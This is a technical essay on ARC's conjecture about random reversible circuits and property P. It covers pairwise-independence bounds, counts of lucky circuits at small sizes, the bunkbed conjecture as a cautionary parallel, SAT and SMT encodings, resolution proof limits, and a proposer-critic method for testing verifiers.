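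Even if the conjecture is true, pseudorandomness against polynomial-time observers does not by itself make P rare. A counterexample starts with a pseudorandom permutation and pairs each input x ending in n zeros with x′, which is x with its last bit flipped. It swaps their outputs whenever x's output ends in n zeros (a hit) and x′'s does not. An observer can detect the change only by querying an altered input, which a polynomial number of queries will almost never do. But a hit now survives only if both outputs in the pair ended in n zeros. On average this happens for one pair, so the altered permutation has P with probability about 37%. Hilton's inference therefore needs either security against observers who can make roughly 2^n queries or a statistical argument.

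A statistical argument is available, and it needs much less than pseudorandomness. Let X be the number of hits, whose average is 2^n. Suppose the circuits are pairwise independent: the outputs of any two different inputs are distributed as they would be under a uniform permutation. The variance of X is then below 2^n. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average,

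Pr(X = 0) ≤ Var(X) / (2^n)² < 2^n / 2^(2n) = 2^(−n).

This is far weaker than the random model's e^(−2^n), but it implies that fewer than 1% of circuits satisfy P for n ≥ 7.

Random reversible circuits are known to come very close to pairwise independence, the t = 2 case of t-wise independence, which concerns t inputs at a time. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (Chen, Haah and colleagues, 2024) shows that on n wires about n²t random gates, up to logarithmic factors, achieve t-wise independence approximately. ARC's circuits have enough gates, with n³ on 3n wires, but each layer has n gates that cover all the wires in a fresh random arrangement, and none of the papers cited here treats that layout. *Faster Mixing of Higher-Dimensional Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and Kocurek, 2024) describes two kinds of circuit in earlier work: some have one gate per layer on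 any three wires, and others have many gates per layer, each fixed on neighbouring wires. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025), which ARC cites, treats fixed layouts on a line or a grid. *Optimal Scaling of Unitary Design Formation in U(1)-Symmetric Random Circuits* (2026) comes nearer to ARC's layout. In its construction, gates are drawn one at a time, those that share no wire run in parallel, and a circuit that is still too deep is replaced with one that does nothing.

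A short derivation closes most of the gap. Follow two inputs through a circuit. Each random step shrinks their departure from uniform behaviour by a factor of 1 − Δ or better, where Δ is called the spectral gap. For one gate on three random wires, He and O'Donnell prove a bound that, for pairs of inputs, makes Δ at least c/n for some constant c. (They use their restricted gates, and ARC's uniformly chosen gates do at least as well.) Now consider a whole layer. Averaging over all 40,320 gates on three given wires is a projection in the sense of linear algebra. The gates in a layer act on different wires, so their projections commute, and a product of commuting projections is never larger than any one of them. A layer therefore shrinks the departure at least as much as a single random gate does. After L layers,

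Pr(P) ≤ 2^(−n) + 4^n · (1 − c/n)^L.

The last term drops below 2^(−n) once L is a large enough constant multiple of n². For circuits of that depth, P is exponentially rare, as Neyman guessed, and the original and weak versions of the conjecture are equivalent for large n.

The derivation does not cover ARC's distribution, which has exactly n² layers, because it counts the effect of only one of the n gates in each layer. The true value of Δ for a layer is probably close to a constant. For example, two inputs that differ on one wire have a 3/7 probability of still differing on only one wire after a layer. If Δ is constant, n² layers are more than enough for large n, but this still needs to be proved. The gap hardly matters for the conjecture, since ARC asks only for circuits deep enough to mix well and could make them a few times deeper.

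None of this makes the circuits pseudorandom. Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured in 2005 that approximate 4-wise independence is enough to make permutations composed of simple local steps pseudorandom. *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) refuted this with a counterexample that extends to k-wise independence for any constant k. The bound on P still holds because it concerns only the number of hits, not what an observer can detect.

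### Luck and structure at small sizes

Enumeration is useful only if the circuits it finds resemble those the conjecture is about. By the earlier count, no circuit at n = 20 should have P by chance, but many do at small n.

A simple structural cause gives a baseline for comparison. Take one of the n input bits that must be 0 for a hit. A random gate copies it to a given output wire, unchanged or negated, with probability 2 × 576/40,320 = 1/35. There are three output wires, so the bit survives the gate with probability 3/35. Suppose it survives every layer, ends up negated, and comes out on one of the last n wires. The output then has a 1 where a hit needs a 0, and the circuit has P. With d layers, the probability that this happens to at least one of the n bits is about

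(n/6) · (3/35)^d.

In ARC's distribution, d = n². At n = 2 the formula gives about 1.8 × 10^(−5) and the random model gives 0.46%, so P is about 250 times more likely to arise by chance than from this cause. A complete list of the circuits with P at n = 2 would probably consist mostly of circuits with no explanation beyond the list of their 16 outputs. Chance remains the more likely source up to n = 6. At n = 7 the surviving bit becomes more likely by a factor of several thousand, and the ratio then grows extremely fast, because e^(−2^n) shrinks much faster than (3/35)^(n²). The same formula shows that the true share of circuits with P, though exponentially small, is far larger than e^(−2^n).

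Lucky circuits become a small minority at n = 7 but still exist. Repeating the n = 20 count for smaller circuits gives more than 10^8,500 lucky ones at n = 15 and fewer than 10^(−555) at n = 16. The intuition behind the conjecture therefore starts to apply at n = 16, where circuits have 48 wires and 4,096 gates and are far too numerous to list exhaustively. A small circuit that has P for no visible reason does not count against ARC's argument, which gives no grounds to expect a reason at that size.

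### What ARC's experiments found

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) inspected small circuits with P and found their structure obvious. When a commenter asked why a circuit drawn uniformly from all those of depth n with P should have a short explanation, Neyman replied that ARC had generated its small circuits this way. He gave no sizes or counts.

The calculation above suggests that the structure was so obvious because, with only n layers instead of n², far fewer gates can change a given bit. At n = 4, the probability that a circuit has P because of a surviving bit is about 3.6 × 10^(−5), nearly a thousand times the 3.8 × 10^(−8) probability of having P by chance under the random model. Randomly drawn shallow circuits with P will therefore almost always contain negated bits or similar patterns.

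This would be so whether the conjecture is true or false, because completeness covers every circuit with P, while uniform sampling finds the most common causes of P. If one in 10^50 of the circuits with P had no short explanation at large n, the conjecture could fail, but no feasible sample would show it. A more informative experiment would discard every circuit whose P follows from a surviving bit or another recognised pattern and study the rest. At the sizes a machine can sample, though, the rest would include circuits that have P by chance, which are not evidence for or against the conjecture. The experiments show that obvious structure usually causes P in shallow circuits, but they are at most weak evidence about the rare cases on which the conjecture depends.

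### The bunkbed conjecture

Small cases have misled mathematicians before, and a recent example has some of the same features. In 1985 the physicist Pieter Kasteleyn posed the bunkbed conjecture, which concerns graphs, networks of points (vertices) joined by edges. The construction places a copy of a graph above the original, like the upper bunk of a bed, and joins some of the vertices to their copies with vertical posts. Each edge other than the posts is then deleted independently with probability 1/2. The conjecture states that a path from a vertex u to a vertex v on the same bunk is at least as likely to survive as a path from u to the copy of v on the other bunk. This seems obvious because the second path has to change level.

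Gladkov, Pak and Zimin first tried to refute the bunkbed conjecture by computer, as they describe in *The bunkbed conjecture is false* (2025). They tested every connected graph with at most eight vertices, and even a stronger form of the conjecture held for all of them. They then trained a neural network to propose graphs with 20 or 30 vertices that brought the two probabilities the conjecture compares as close together as possible, and estimated each probability from 4,000 random trials. The gap fell below 0.01, close to the sampling error, but its sign never changed. They stopped after six runs on a university computing cluster. At the time, they saw no evidence that an experimental approach could ever succeed.

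The refutation built on a counterexample that Lawrence Hollom found in 2024 to a version of the conjecture for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join three vertices. His example has ten vertices and six edges, so it is small enough to check by hand. In it, a path to the other bunk has probability 13/64, compared with 12/64 for a path within the same bunk. Gladkov and colleagues replaced each of the six edges with a large ordinary graph that behaves in nearly the same way. The resulting graph has 7,222 vertices and 14,442 edges, and the two probabilities differ by less than 10^(−4,331). A computer-assisted calculation shows that 82 vertices are enough, but the difference is then about 10^(−47), still far too small for any sampling experiment to detect.

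Quanta Magazine's *Math's 'Bunkbed Conjecture' Has Been Debunked* (2024) recounts that Igor Pak distrusted the bunkbed conjecture from the start because it covered every conceivable graph. ARC's completeness condition is just as broad, and exhaustive search falls further short of the relevant sizes than it did for the bunkbed conjecture. Gladkov and colleagues checked all graphs up to eight vertices, and the smallest counterexample they report has about ten times as many. For ARC's circuits, exhaustive search stops at 6 wires, and chance remains a sufficient explanation up to 45 wires.

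The comparison suggests where a sceptic might search by computer for a counterexample to ARC's conjecture. It does not make the conjecture any more likely to be false, because many conjectures that survive small cases are true. Hollom's example was small because hyperedges can do things that no small piece of ordinary graph can. A sceptic could similarly allow circuits a more powerful kind of gate, search for a small circuit that has P for no apparent reason, and then try to imitate the powerful gates with many three-bit ones. A single circuit found this way would refute at most one particular verifier, so the sceptic would also need a construction that works for every n.

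## SAT and SMT solvers on a single circuit

Listing every circuit is impossible beyond six wires, but a solver works on only one circuit at a time. The first step is to encode whether that circuit has a hit as a Boolean formula in the standard form that SAT solvers accept.

### From a circuit to a formula

The standard input to a SAT solver is a formula written as a list of clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and the formula is true when every clause is true. Translating a circuit into this form takes one variable for each wire at the start and another for each wire after every layer. The Alignment Research Center's circuits have 3n wires and n² layers, so they need 3n(n² + 1) variables.

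Each gate then needs clauses that describe what it does. For each of its eight possible inputs and each of its three output bits, one clause states what that bit must be. Suppose a gate sends 010 to 110. One of its clauses states that if the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ are 0, 1, 0, then the first output y₁ is 1:

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ or y₁).

This gives 24 clauses per gate. Another 2n clauses, with one variable each, set the last n input bits and the last n output bits to zero. At n = 20 the formula has 24,060 variables and 192,040 clauses. Solvers can handle some formulas with millions of each, so size alone is not an obstacle. The translation is a form of the Tseitin transformation, which takes time proportional to the number of gates (Kondratiev, Gribanova and Semenov, 2026, *Efficient Parallel Algorithm for Decomposing Hard CircuitSAT Instances*).

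A circuit on three wires is small enough to work by hand. Call the input bits a, b and c. Since n = 1, a hit is an input with c = 0 for which the third wire also ends at 0. The circuit has three gates:

- gate 1 flips the third wire if the first wire is 1;
- gate 2 flips the first wire;
- gate 3 flips the third wire if the first wire is 1.

Let p be the value of the third wire after gate 1, q the value of the first wire after gate 2, and r the value of the third wire at the end. The second wire never matters. Write ⊕ for "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The clauses are:

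- for gate 1, p = a ⊕ c: (p or c or not a), (not p or c or a), (p or not c or a), (not p or not c or not a);
- for gate 2, q = not a: (q or a), (not q or not a);
- for gate 3, r = p ⊕ q: (r or p or not q), (r or not p or q), (not r or p or q), (not r or not p or not q);
- for a hit: (not c), (not r).

With c = 0, gate 1 forces p = a. With r = 0, gate 3 forces p = q. But gate 2 makes q the opposite of a, so the clauses contradict each other and the circuit has P. The third wire flips exactly once, at gate 1 if a is 1 and at gate 3 if a is 0, so it cannot both start and end at 0.

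If gate 3 is changed to flip the third wire only when the first two wires are both 1, the new formula has the solution a = b = c = 0, with p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0. This is a hit because the circuit sends 000 to 100, which anyone can confirm by running it.

SMT solvers accept the same question in a more convenient form, because they can treat a block of bits as a single object, a bit-vector. The condition for a hit then becomes a statement that two blocks each equal zero. SMT solvers also have rules for operations on whole blocks, such as addition and rotation, and can simplify an expression before breaking it into bits. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) applies the SMT solver Z3 to a keystream generator, a circuit that outputs new secret bits at every clock tick. The formula contains one copy of the generator for each tick, and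 the only unknown is a 128-bit key. ARC's random circuits contain no such blocks to exploit, because each gate acts on three randomly chosen wires. An SMT solver would help more with a circuit built from arithmetic operations.

### What a solver has to beat

A solver is useful only if it is faster than running the circuit on one input after another. A typical random circuit has about 2^n hits among the 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, so trying these inputs one by one finds a hit after about 2^n runs. Confirming that a circuit has P this way requires running it on all 2^(2n) inputs. The table gives estimated times for one processor core that handles 64 inputs at once, spends ten operations on each gate and performs three billion operations a second.

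| n | Gates | Runs to find a hit | Time | Runs to confirm P | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10^3 | under 1 ms | 10^6 | 0.05 s |
| 20 | 8,000 | 10^6 | 0.4 s | 10^12 | 5 days |
| 25 | 15,625 | 3 × 10^7 | 27 s | 10^15 | 29 years |
| 30 | 27,000 | 10^9 | 25 minutes | 10^18 | 51,000 years |

Running the circuit backwards does not make P easier to confirm. If a tester who ignores the gates has not tried some input x ending in n zeros, and has not traced some output y ending in n zeros back to its source, then x might still map to y. The tester must therefore try all 2^(2n) such inputs or trace back all 2^(2n) such outputs.

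Ordinary design errors in reversible circuits are much easier to find than hits. Burgholzer, Wille and Kueng prove in *Characteristics of Reversible Circuits for Error Detection* that if a single error affects k wires, a random input exposes it with probability at least 2^(−(k−1)), whatever the size of the circuit. For one wrong three-bit gate, this is at least one input in four. Later gates cannot cancel the error because they always send different strings to different outputs. By contrast, a circuit with n = 20 may have just one hit among its 2^40 relevant inputs. Reversibility alone does not make circuits easy to verify, however. Burgholzer and Wille show in *Exploiting Reversible Computing for Verification* that replacing a circuit's ordinary gates with reversible ones leaves some errors as hard to detect as before.

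A solver has to use the circuit's gates to do better than testing inputs one by one. Most modern solvers do this with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of a variable, works out the consequences and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a clause that excludes the combination of guesses that caused it. One learned clause can rule out a huge number of inputs, but how many depends on the circuit.

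### How far solvers get

The closest published experiments test whether two reversible circuits compute the same permutation. Jordan (2013) proved this problem coNP-complete in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, so it is as hard in the worst case as deciding P. *Exploiting Inherent Characteristics of Reversible Circuits for Faster Combinational Equivalence Checking* (Amarú, Gaillardon and colleagues, 2016) attaches one circuit to the reverse of the other and uses a solver to search for an input that the combined circuit changes. If there is none, the two circuits are equivalent.

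The solver took 570 seconds to prove two circuits equivalent, each with 15 wires and about 10,000 gates. An earlier method took 5,694 seconds. When one circuit contained an error, the solver detected it in half a second. But 15 wires allow only 32,768 inputs, which one core could try in a few hundredths of a second on the table's assumptions, so the solver's proof was thousands of times slower than brute force. These circuits compute a function from a set of deliberately unstructured benchmarks. The solver did much better than brute force on parts of a processor. It proved two 256-wire versions of one component equivalent in under two hours, while trying all 2^256 inputs would be infeasible.

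Part of the speed came from treating XORs as linear equations and solving them by Gaussian elimination. In the three-wire example, adding the equations for the three gates gives c ⊕ r = 1, so c and r cannot both be 0. Only 1,344 of ARC's 40,320 gates, or 1 in 30, consist entirely of XORs and negations, so this method would help much less on random circuits.

Newer solvers, even on larger machines, are still slow when a circuit's structure is hard to exploit. Kondratiev and colleagues divide a circuit's inputs into 1,000 intervals, run the solver Kissat on each for up to 500 seconds, and subdivide any interval it doesn't finish. They used this method to prove that a bubble-sort circuit and a selection-sort circuit for thirteen 3-bit numbers are equivalent. The proof took 13 hours on 180 cores, or 98 core-days, although the circuits have only 39 input bits. By the table's estimate, trying all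 2^39 inputs would take less than three core-days if the two circuits had 8,000 gates between them, and they probably have fewer.

Checkers for industrial circuits often avoid such long searches with SAT sweeping. They run both circuits on sample inputs, look for internal wires that agree on every sample, and prove these agreements one at a time, starting near the inputs. This works well when the circuits share intermediate results. *ReVEAL* (2025) extends the approach to optimised multipliers by inferring which design a multiplier follows, then comparing it with a verified template of that design. The name of the design is much like an advice string, because it identifies the structure that makes the check feasible. A solver working on P has only one circuit, with nothing to compare it to unless the advice supplies something.

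Cryptographers also use solvers to invert hash functions, that is, to find an input that produces a given output, which resembles the search for a hit. The full functions are too hard, so they attack versions with fewer steps. Zaikin (2026), in *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256 using parameterized SAT solver*, inverted the core of MD5 with 29 of its 64 steps, SHA-1 with 24 of its 80 and SHA-256 with 19 of its 64, up from 28, 23 and 16 steps in 2012. To gain the single step on MD5, Zaikin had to construct problems of intermediate difficulty between one step and the next and tune the solver on the easier ones. For the older function MD4, Kondratiev and colleagues inverted 43 of 48 steps in 12 hours on 180 cores.

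The steps of a hash function can't be compared one for one with the layers of ARC's circuits, but ARC makes its circuits deep so that they mix their inputs thoroughly, and thorough mixing stops solvers on hash functions. Confirming P should be harder than inverting a hash function, because a solver can stop at the first solution to an inversion problem but must rule out every input to confirm P.

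### The solver's proof as advice

When a solver reports that a formula has no solution, it can also write an unsatisfiability proof. A small, formally verified program or Lean can then check the proof in time polynomial in the combined length of the formula and the proof, so nobody has to trust the solver. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) relied on such proofs in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, where AI coding agents wrote specialised solvers for 189 families of formulas at an average cost of $37 each. Even including proof-checking time, these solvers were on average five times as fast as the best of four recent competition winners on each family. A general-purpose solver built from over a hundred prototypes won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition.

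An existing proof checker can be used to build the verifier V in ARC's conjecture. V translates the circuit into a formula, reads the advice string as a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and accepts if the proof is correct. V never accepts a circuit that lacks P, so it meets the soundness condition of the weak version, just like the verifier that checks ZFC proofs.

A verifier that takes a solver's proof as advice is complete only if every circuit with P has a proof of polynomial length. Some proof always exists, because once the input is fixed, the gate clauses determine every other variable in turn. A proof can therefore go through all 2^(2n) inputs and derive a contradiction from each in at most about 3n³ steps. This takes up to about 2.6 × 10^16 steps at n = 20, and the length grows exponentially with n, so such a proof is too long to serve as advice for large n. The remaining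 question is whether every circuit with P also has a proof of polynomial length.

### Resolution and its limits

Every clause a CDCL solver learns follows from one rule, called resolution. From (A or x) and (B or not x), the rule derives (A or B), where A and B stand for the rest of each clause. A formula has no solution exactly when repeated use of the rule leads to the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) defines such a derivation, called a resolution refutation, and notes that it can be exponentially longer than the formula.

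For the three-wire circuit, nine steps are enough. Four of them combine the gate clauses with (not c) and (not r) to produce (p or not a), (not p or a), (p or not q) and (not p or q). The other five are:

- (not p or a) and (not q or not a) give (not p or not q), which together with (not p or q) gives (not p);
- (p or not a) and (q or a) give (p or q), which together with (p or not q) gives (p);
- (p) and (not p) give the empty clause.

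These nine clauses are the advice string for this circuit. If every resolution refutation of a formula is long, a solver that uses resolution must run for a long time, however good its guesses are. Nordström (2015) recommends studying solvers through their method of reasoning, because this shows what they can and cannot do in principle.

In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to refute the claim that m + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only m holes. Resolution also needs exponentially many steps to refute some sets of XOR constraints, which Gaussian elimination refutes in polynomial time.

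Pigeonhole formulas also produce circuits on which the resolution verifier fails. A reversible circuit can check whether its input describes a valid arrangement of the pigeons by testing one requirement at a time on spare wires. Since no arrangement is valid, ARC's reduction turns this test into a circuit with P. Every wire in that circuit carries a function of the input bits that a formula with only a few alternating levels of "and" and "or" can express. A short resolution proof of P would therefore translate into a short proof of the pigeonhole principle using only such formulas. Miklós Ajtai proved that no such proof has polynomial length. This shows, without any unproved assumption, that the resolution verifier is incomplete.

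These circuits are not a counterexample to the conjecture, because a verifier that can count accepts them easily. One solver in Green and colleagues' experiment used a similar counting argument. It recognised formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved them unsatisfiable by showing that they required more rooks than the rows could hold. Proof formats used in solver competitions also allow reasoning beyond resolution. VeriPB works with linear inequalities, and DRAT lets a proof introduce new variables, as in extended resolution.

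Cook and Reckhow proved in 1979 that a proof system with polynomial-length proofs for every unsatisfiable formula exists if and only if NP = coNP. They defined a proof system as, essentially, a polynomial-time checker that accepts at least one proof of every true statement of propositional logic and no proof of a false one. Deciding P is coNP-hard, so unless NP = coNP, replacing resolution with a stronger proof system would not be enough, and any verifier that makes the conjecture true must make some of the errors the conjecture allows.

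The theorem also applies to proofs that don't use formulas. *On the completeness of transformation rules in reversible logic synthesis* (2026) gives a set of rewriting rules that can turn any reversible circuit with auxiliary bits into any equivalent one, provided that neither circuit leaves unwanted data on its wires. A chain of these rewrites proves that two circuits are equivalent, but, as with local mixing, some equivalent circuits have no short chain between them unless NP = coNP.

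The difficulty disappears if the verifier can ask questions instead of reading a fixed string. In Czerner and colleagues' protocol, a verifier asks two powerful but untrusted programs about a resolution refutation, and the programs cannot communicate with each other. The verifier makes random choices and catches a faulty refutation with high probability, in time roughly proportional to the length of the formula, even if the refutation is exponentially long. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary checker. ARC's verifier cannot ask questions, so everything it needs from the advice must fit in one short string.

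### One very large proof

The best-known large SAT proof in mathematics concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that if you colour each number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some triple will be all one colour. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured so that this doesn't happen. The SAT formula has fewer than 20,000 clauses, but the proof fills about 200 terabytes, hundreds of millions of times the size of the formula. The solver needed about two days on 800 cores. Others can regenerate the full proof from a compressed version of 68 gigabytes.

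The solver found this proof, but nobody knows whether a much shorter one exists. Determining whether proof length grows polynomially or exponentially with formula size would take a family of formulas rather than a single one.

### What a slow solver measures

A circuit may have P for a reason even if a solver runs on it for a month and finds no proof. For example, a solver may make no headway on a circuit disguised by local mixing, even though the record of the rewriting is short advice for that circuit.

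Running times also depend heavily on the method. Zaikin's inversion of 19-step SHA-256 took 18 hours and 33 minutes on 192 cores. A few months later, Wain (2026) used an algebraic method to solve a stricter version of the problem, in which the input must also have the standard padding. This took a median of 19.5 seconds on one core after 18 seconds of preparation. The paper, *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, also inverts 20 steps. Zaikin's inversion used over 300,000 times as many core-seconds as the algebraic method. Green and colleagues' solver for one family of parity formulas beat the competition winners by a similar factor. Both methods gained their speed by exploiting structure that general-purpose solvers had not.

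A short running time can also be misleading. On another family, a specialised solver was 917 times as fast as the best competition winner, but more than three times slower once Green and colleagues added the time to check its proofs. The solver wrote its proofs quickly, but they took a long time to check. What matters for the conjecture is the length of the proof and the computation needed to check it, not the time taken to find it. Faster algorithms, such as the one for 3-SAT that overturned the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, do not shorten the shortest resolution proof of any formula.

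A short proof, by contrast, is evidence about its circuit, because the proof is itself a valid advice string. An experimenter could run a solver on a family of circuits with P at increasing n and record how fast the proofs grow. Polynomial growth would suggest that a proof checker can handle the whole family. Exponential growth would make the family a good test for other verifiers. The circuits would have to be constructed deliberately, because random sampling finds circuits with P only up to about n = 4. At those sizes, there are at most 256 inputs to rule out, so every circuit with P has a short proof, whether or not its structure explains why P holds.

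## Searching for circuits that defeat a proposed verifier

A solver can settle single circuits, and it can also help test a proposed verifier V. The proposer states V exactly, with explicit limits on advice length and running time. A critic then searches for a circuit that has P but for which no advice string makes V accept. If the critic finds one, the proposer works out why that circuit has P and changes V to accept circuits of that kind, and the critic searches again. A verifier that accepted everything would survive every such search, so each repaired V must also pass a soundness test on random circuits.

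### The search as a single formula

The critic wants to know whether this statement is true:

there is a circuit C such that, for every input x and every advice string π, x is not a hit of C and V rejects C with π.

An ordinary SAT solver handles only "there is" statements. A formula that also contains "for every" is a quantified Boolean formula (QBF) and needs a different kind of solver. Formulas like this one, which switch once from "there is" to "for every", are common enough to have their own track at the QBF Gallery (2026), an evaluation of QBF solvers.

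Janota, Klieber and colleagues (2026), in *Solving QBF with Counterexample Guided Refinement*, break the problem into ordinary SAT questions. Applied to V, their method keeps a list of inputs and advice strings, which starts empty, and repeats two steps:

- It asks a SAT solver for a circuit that has no hit among the listed inputs and that V rejects with every listed advice string. If there is no such circuit, V misses nothing at this size.
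- It asks whether the circuit has a hit anywhere, or whether V accepts it with any advice string at all. If so, the offending input or string goes on the list. If not, the circuit defeats V.

Every round adds something new to the list, so with ℓ bits of advice the loop ends after at most 2^(2n) + 2^ℓ rounds. It can end much sooner, because one entry may rule out a huge number of circuits. But each entry adds another copy of the circuit or of V to the formula, so the solver can run out of memory. *QBF Solving by Counterexample-guided Expansion* (2016) relates this approach to program synthesis, where a computer looks for a program that works on every input. It also warns that recursive solvers of this kind scale poorly as the number of quantifier alternations grows, though the critic's formula has only one.

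Describing a circuit takes 144 bits at n = 2 (16 for each of the eight gates and 4 for the wiring of each of the four layers) and 513 bits at n = 3. The closest published experiments on how large a circuit such a search can handle are on exact synthesis, the problem of finding the smallest circuit for a given function, which has the same logical form. In *Quantified Synthesis of Reversible Logic*, Wille, Le and colleagues (2008) used binary decision diagrams, which store Boolean functions compactly as graphs, to find a smallest reversible circuit for a function on four wires. The circuit had 12 gates, and the search took 838 seconds. A QBF solver and two SAT-based methods failed to finish within 2,000 seconds. Golubitsky and Maslov (2011), in *A Study of Optimal 4-bit Reversible Toffoli Circuits and Their Synthesis*, presented an algorithm that finds a smallest circuit for any permutation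 on four wires.

More recent work has not raised the limit much. *Circuit Minimization with QBF-Based Exact Synthesis* (Reichl, Slivovsky and Szeider, 2023) puts it at about ten gates for ordinary circuits. For quantum circuits, *Provably optimal exact gate synthesis from a discrete gate set* (Gouzien and Sangouard, 2025) reports a SAT-based method whose running time grows double-exponentially with the number of qubits. In *Heuristic and Optimal Synthesis of CNOT and Clifford Circuits* (2025), a SAT-based method timed out on almost every circuit with six or more qubits. *Optimal Layout-Aware CNOT Circuit Synthesis with Qubit Permutation* (2024) notes that QBF solvers are also less mature than SAT solvers. In *eSLIM*, Reichl, Slivovsky and Szeider cut their running times substantially by switching from QBF back to a plain SAT formula.

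ARC's circuits have six wires and eight gates at n = 2, and nine wires and 27 gates at n = 3. The critic's task is easier than exact synthesis in one respect, because the critic can use any circuit that has P. At n = 2, about one random circuit in 220 has it. Only the condition on the advice is hard to satisfy. A complete search therefore looks feasible at n = 2 for a simple verifier, but probably not at n = 3 unless the critic restricts the gates.

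### Testing soundness by sampling

Soundness needs a separate test, in which the tester draws random circuits from ARC's distribution and uses a SAT solver to check whether any advice string makes V accept each one. For the weak version, the tester first tries inputs to find a hit and discards the rare circuits that have none.

If V accepts at least 1% of random circuits, the chance that it accepts none of N samples is at most 0.99^N, which falls below 5% at N = 299 and below 1% at N = 459. More samples are needed when V's acceptance rate is close to 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from 1%, with a 5% chance of a mistake either way, takes about 3,100 circuits, and distinguishing 0.9% from 1% takes about 100,000.

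These numbers do not depend on n. The test also doesn't need any circuits with P, so it works at sizes where the critic could never find one by sampling. The solver is the bottleneck because it has to prove, for each sample, that no advice string works. The tester must count every timeout as a possible acceptance.

### A verifier that follows parities

A simple verifier illustrates the loop. Its advice string specifies one set of wires before the first layer and one after each layer. The first and last sets must be non-empty and draw only from the last n wires. The parity of a set is 1 if an odd number of its wires carry a 1, and 0 otherwise.

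V checks the sets one gate at a time. For each gate, it compares the parity of the gate's input wires in the earlier set with the parity of its output wires in the later set. The two must be equal in all eight rows of the gate's table or opposite in all eight. If every gate passes, the parity of the last set equals the parity of the first, flipped once for each "opposite" gate. V accepts if the number of flips is odd. An input ending in n zeros then starts with parity 0 and finishes with parity 1, so at least one of the last n output bits is 1 and the input is not a hit.

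V therefore never accepts a circuit that lacks P, and its advice needs only about three bits per gate. Gaussian elimination can find valid advice or show that there is none, so testing V does not require a solver. This works because if two sequences of sets pass the gate checks, then so does their sum (at each stage, the wires in exactly one of the two sets).

At n = 1, V is complete. All 576 gates that satisfy P negate the bit on the third wire, so the advice specifies that wire before and after the gate.

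V fails at n = 2 on a circuit with six wires, numbered 1 to 6, where wires 5 and 6 start at 0 on the inputs that matter. In the first layer, a gate on wires 1, 2 and 6 flips wire 6 unless wire 1 is 1 and wire 2 is 0. In the second layer, a gate on wires 1, 3 and 5 flips wire 5 if wire 1 is 1. The other gates do nothing.

| Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Final value of wires 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 01 |
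| 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 |

The last two bits are never both 0, so the circuit has P. But wires 5 and 6 are each sometimes 0, and when both are 1 their parity is 0. No parity of the last two bits is always 1, so there is nothing for V to accept.

Most circuits with P at n = 2 defeat V. A random gate maps a given parity of its inputs to some parity of its outputs with probability 7 × 2 × 576/40,320 = 1/5. Tracking the parities through four layers suggests that V accepts about 0.008% of random circuits. About 0.46% of random circuits have P, so V accepts roughly 2% of the circuits with P.

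**Splitting into cases.** The obvious repair is to let the advice split the inputs into cases by fixing some of the 2n free input bits, and give a separate sequence of sets for each case. V then checks each gate only on the rows that agree with the known values. Two cases are enough in the example. If wire 1 is 0, the first layer always flips wire 6, and if it is 1, the second layer always flips wire 5.

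The repaired V needs a limit on the number of cases, since otherwise the advice could make every input a separate case. Suppose the limit is the square of the number of gates, or n⁶. There are 4^n relevant inputs, which is less than n⁶ for every n from 2 to 9. V is complete at those sizes, but only because it can check every relevant input individually.

The critic can defeat V at larger sizes by replacing wire 1 in the example with X, the parity of the first n wires, and wire 2 with Y, the parity of the next n. Computing each takes only n − 1 additional XOR gates. A case that fixes fewer than n input bits leaves both X and Y undetermined, so the last two bits can still be 01, 10 or 11, and no parity is always 1. Every case must therefore fix at least n bits, so it covers at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) inputs. V needs at least 2^n cases, which exceeds n⁶ for n ≥ 30.

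The proposer can respond by allowing cases such as "X is 0" and "X is 1", which again reduces the number of cases to two. The critic can then make X and Y majority votes instead of parities. A similar counting argument shows V now needs at least 2^(n/2) cases, so the proposer has to extend V so that it can count.

This can go on for a long time, because each of these verifiers accepts a circuit only after proving that it has P. Unless NP = coNP, no such verifier accepts every circuit with P, so the proposer eventually has to let V accept some circuits without proving that they have P.

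### Accepting on suspicion

A looser verifier accepts any circuit that shows signs of not being random. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post, Hilton gives the example of counting the types of gate. On average, one gate in 30 in a random circuit consists entirely of XORs and negations, so at n = 20 about 267 of the 8,000 gates are of this type, with a standard deviation of 16. Suppose V accepts whenever the count differs from 267 by more than 100. It then accepts fewer than one random circuit in ten million, but it accepts any circuit padded mainly with gates that do nothing, including the parity and majority examples above when they are padded to ARC's size.

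The critic can get around the rule by filling the rest of the circuit with gates that cancel. At n = 20, suppose the first layer negates every bit, the next 199 layers are random, the following 199 are their inverses in reverse order, and the last layer does nothing. The circuit still negates every bit, so it has P, and the critic can easily pick random layers that keep the gate counts normal. The parity verifier also misses this circuit, because no parity is likely to survive 199 random layers. V can be repaired with a rule that accepts any circuit containing a long run of layers followed by its own inverse, a pattern that almost never occurs in random circuits. If the critic then hides this pattern by local mixing, the record of the rewriting serves as advice.

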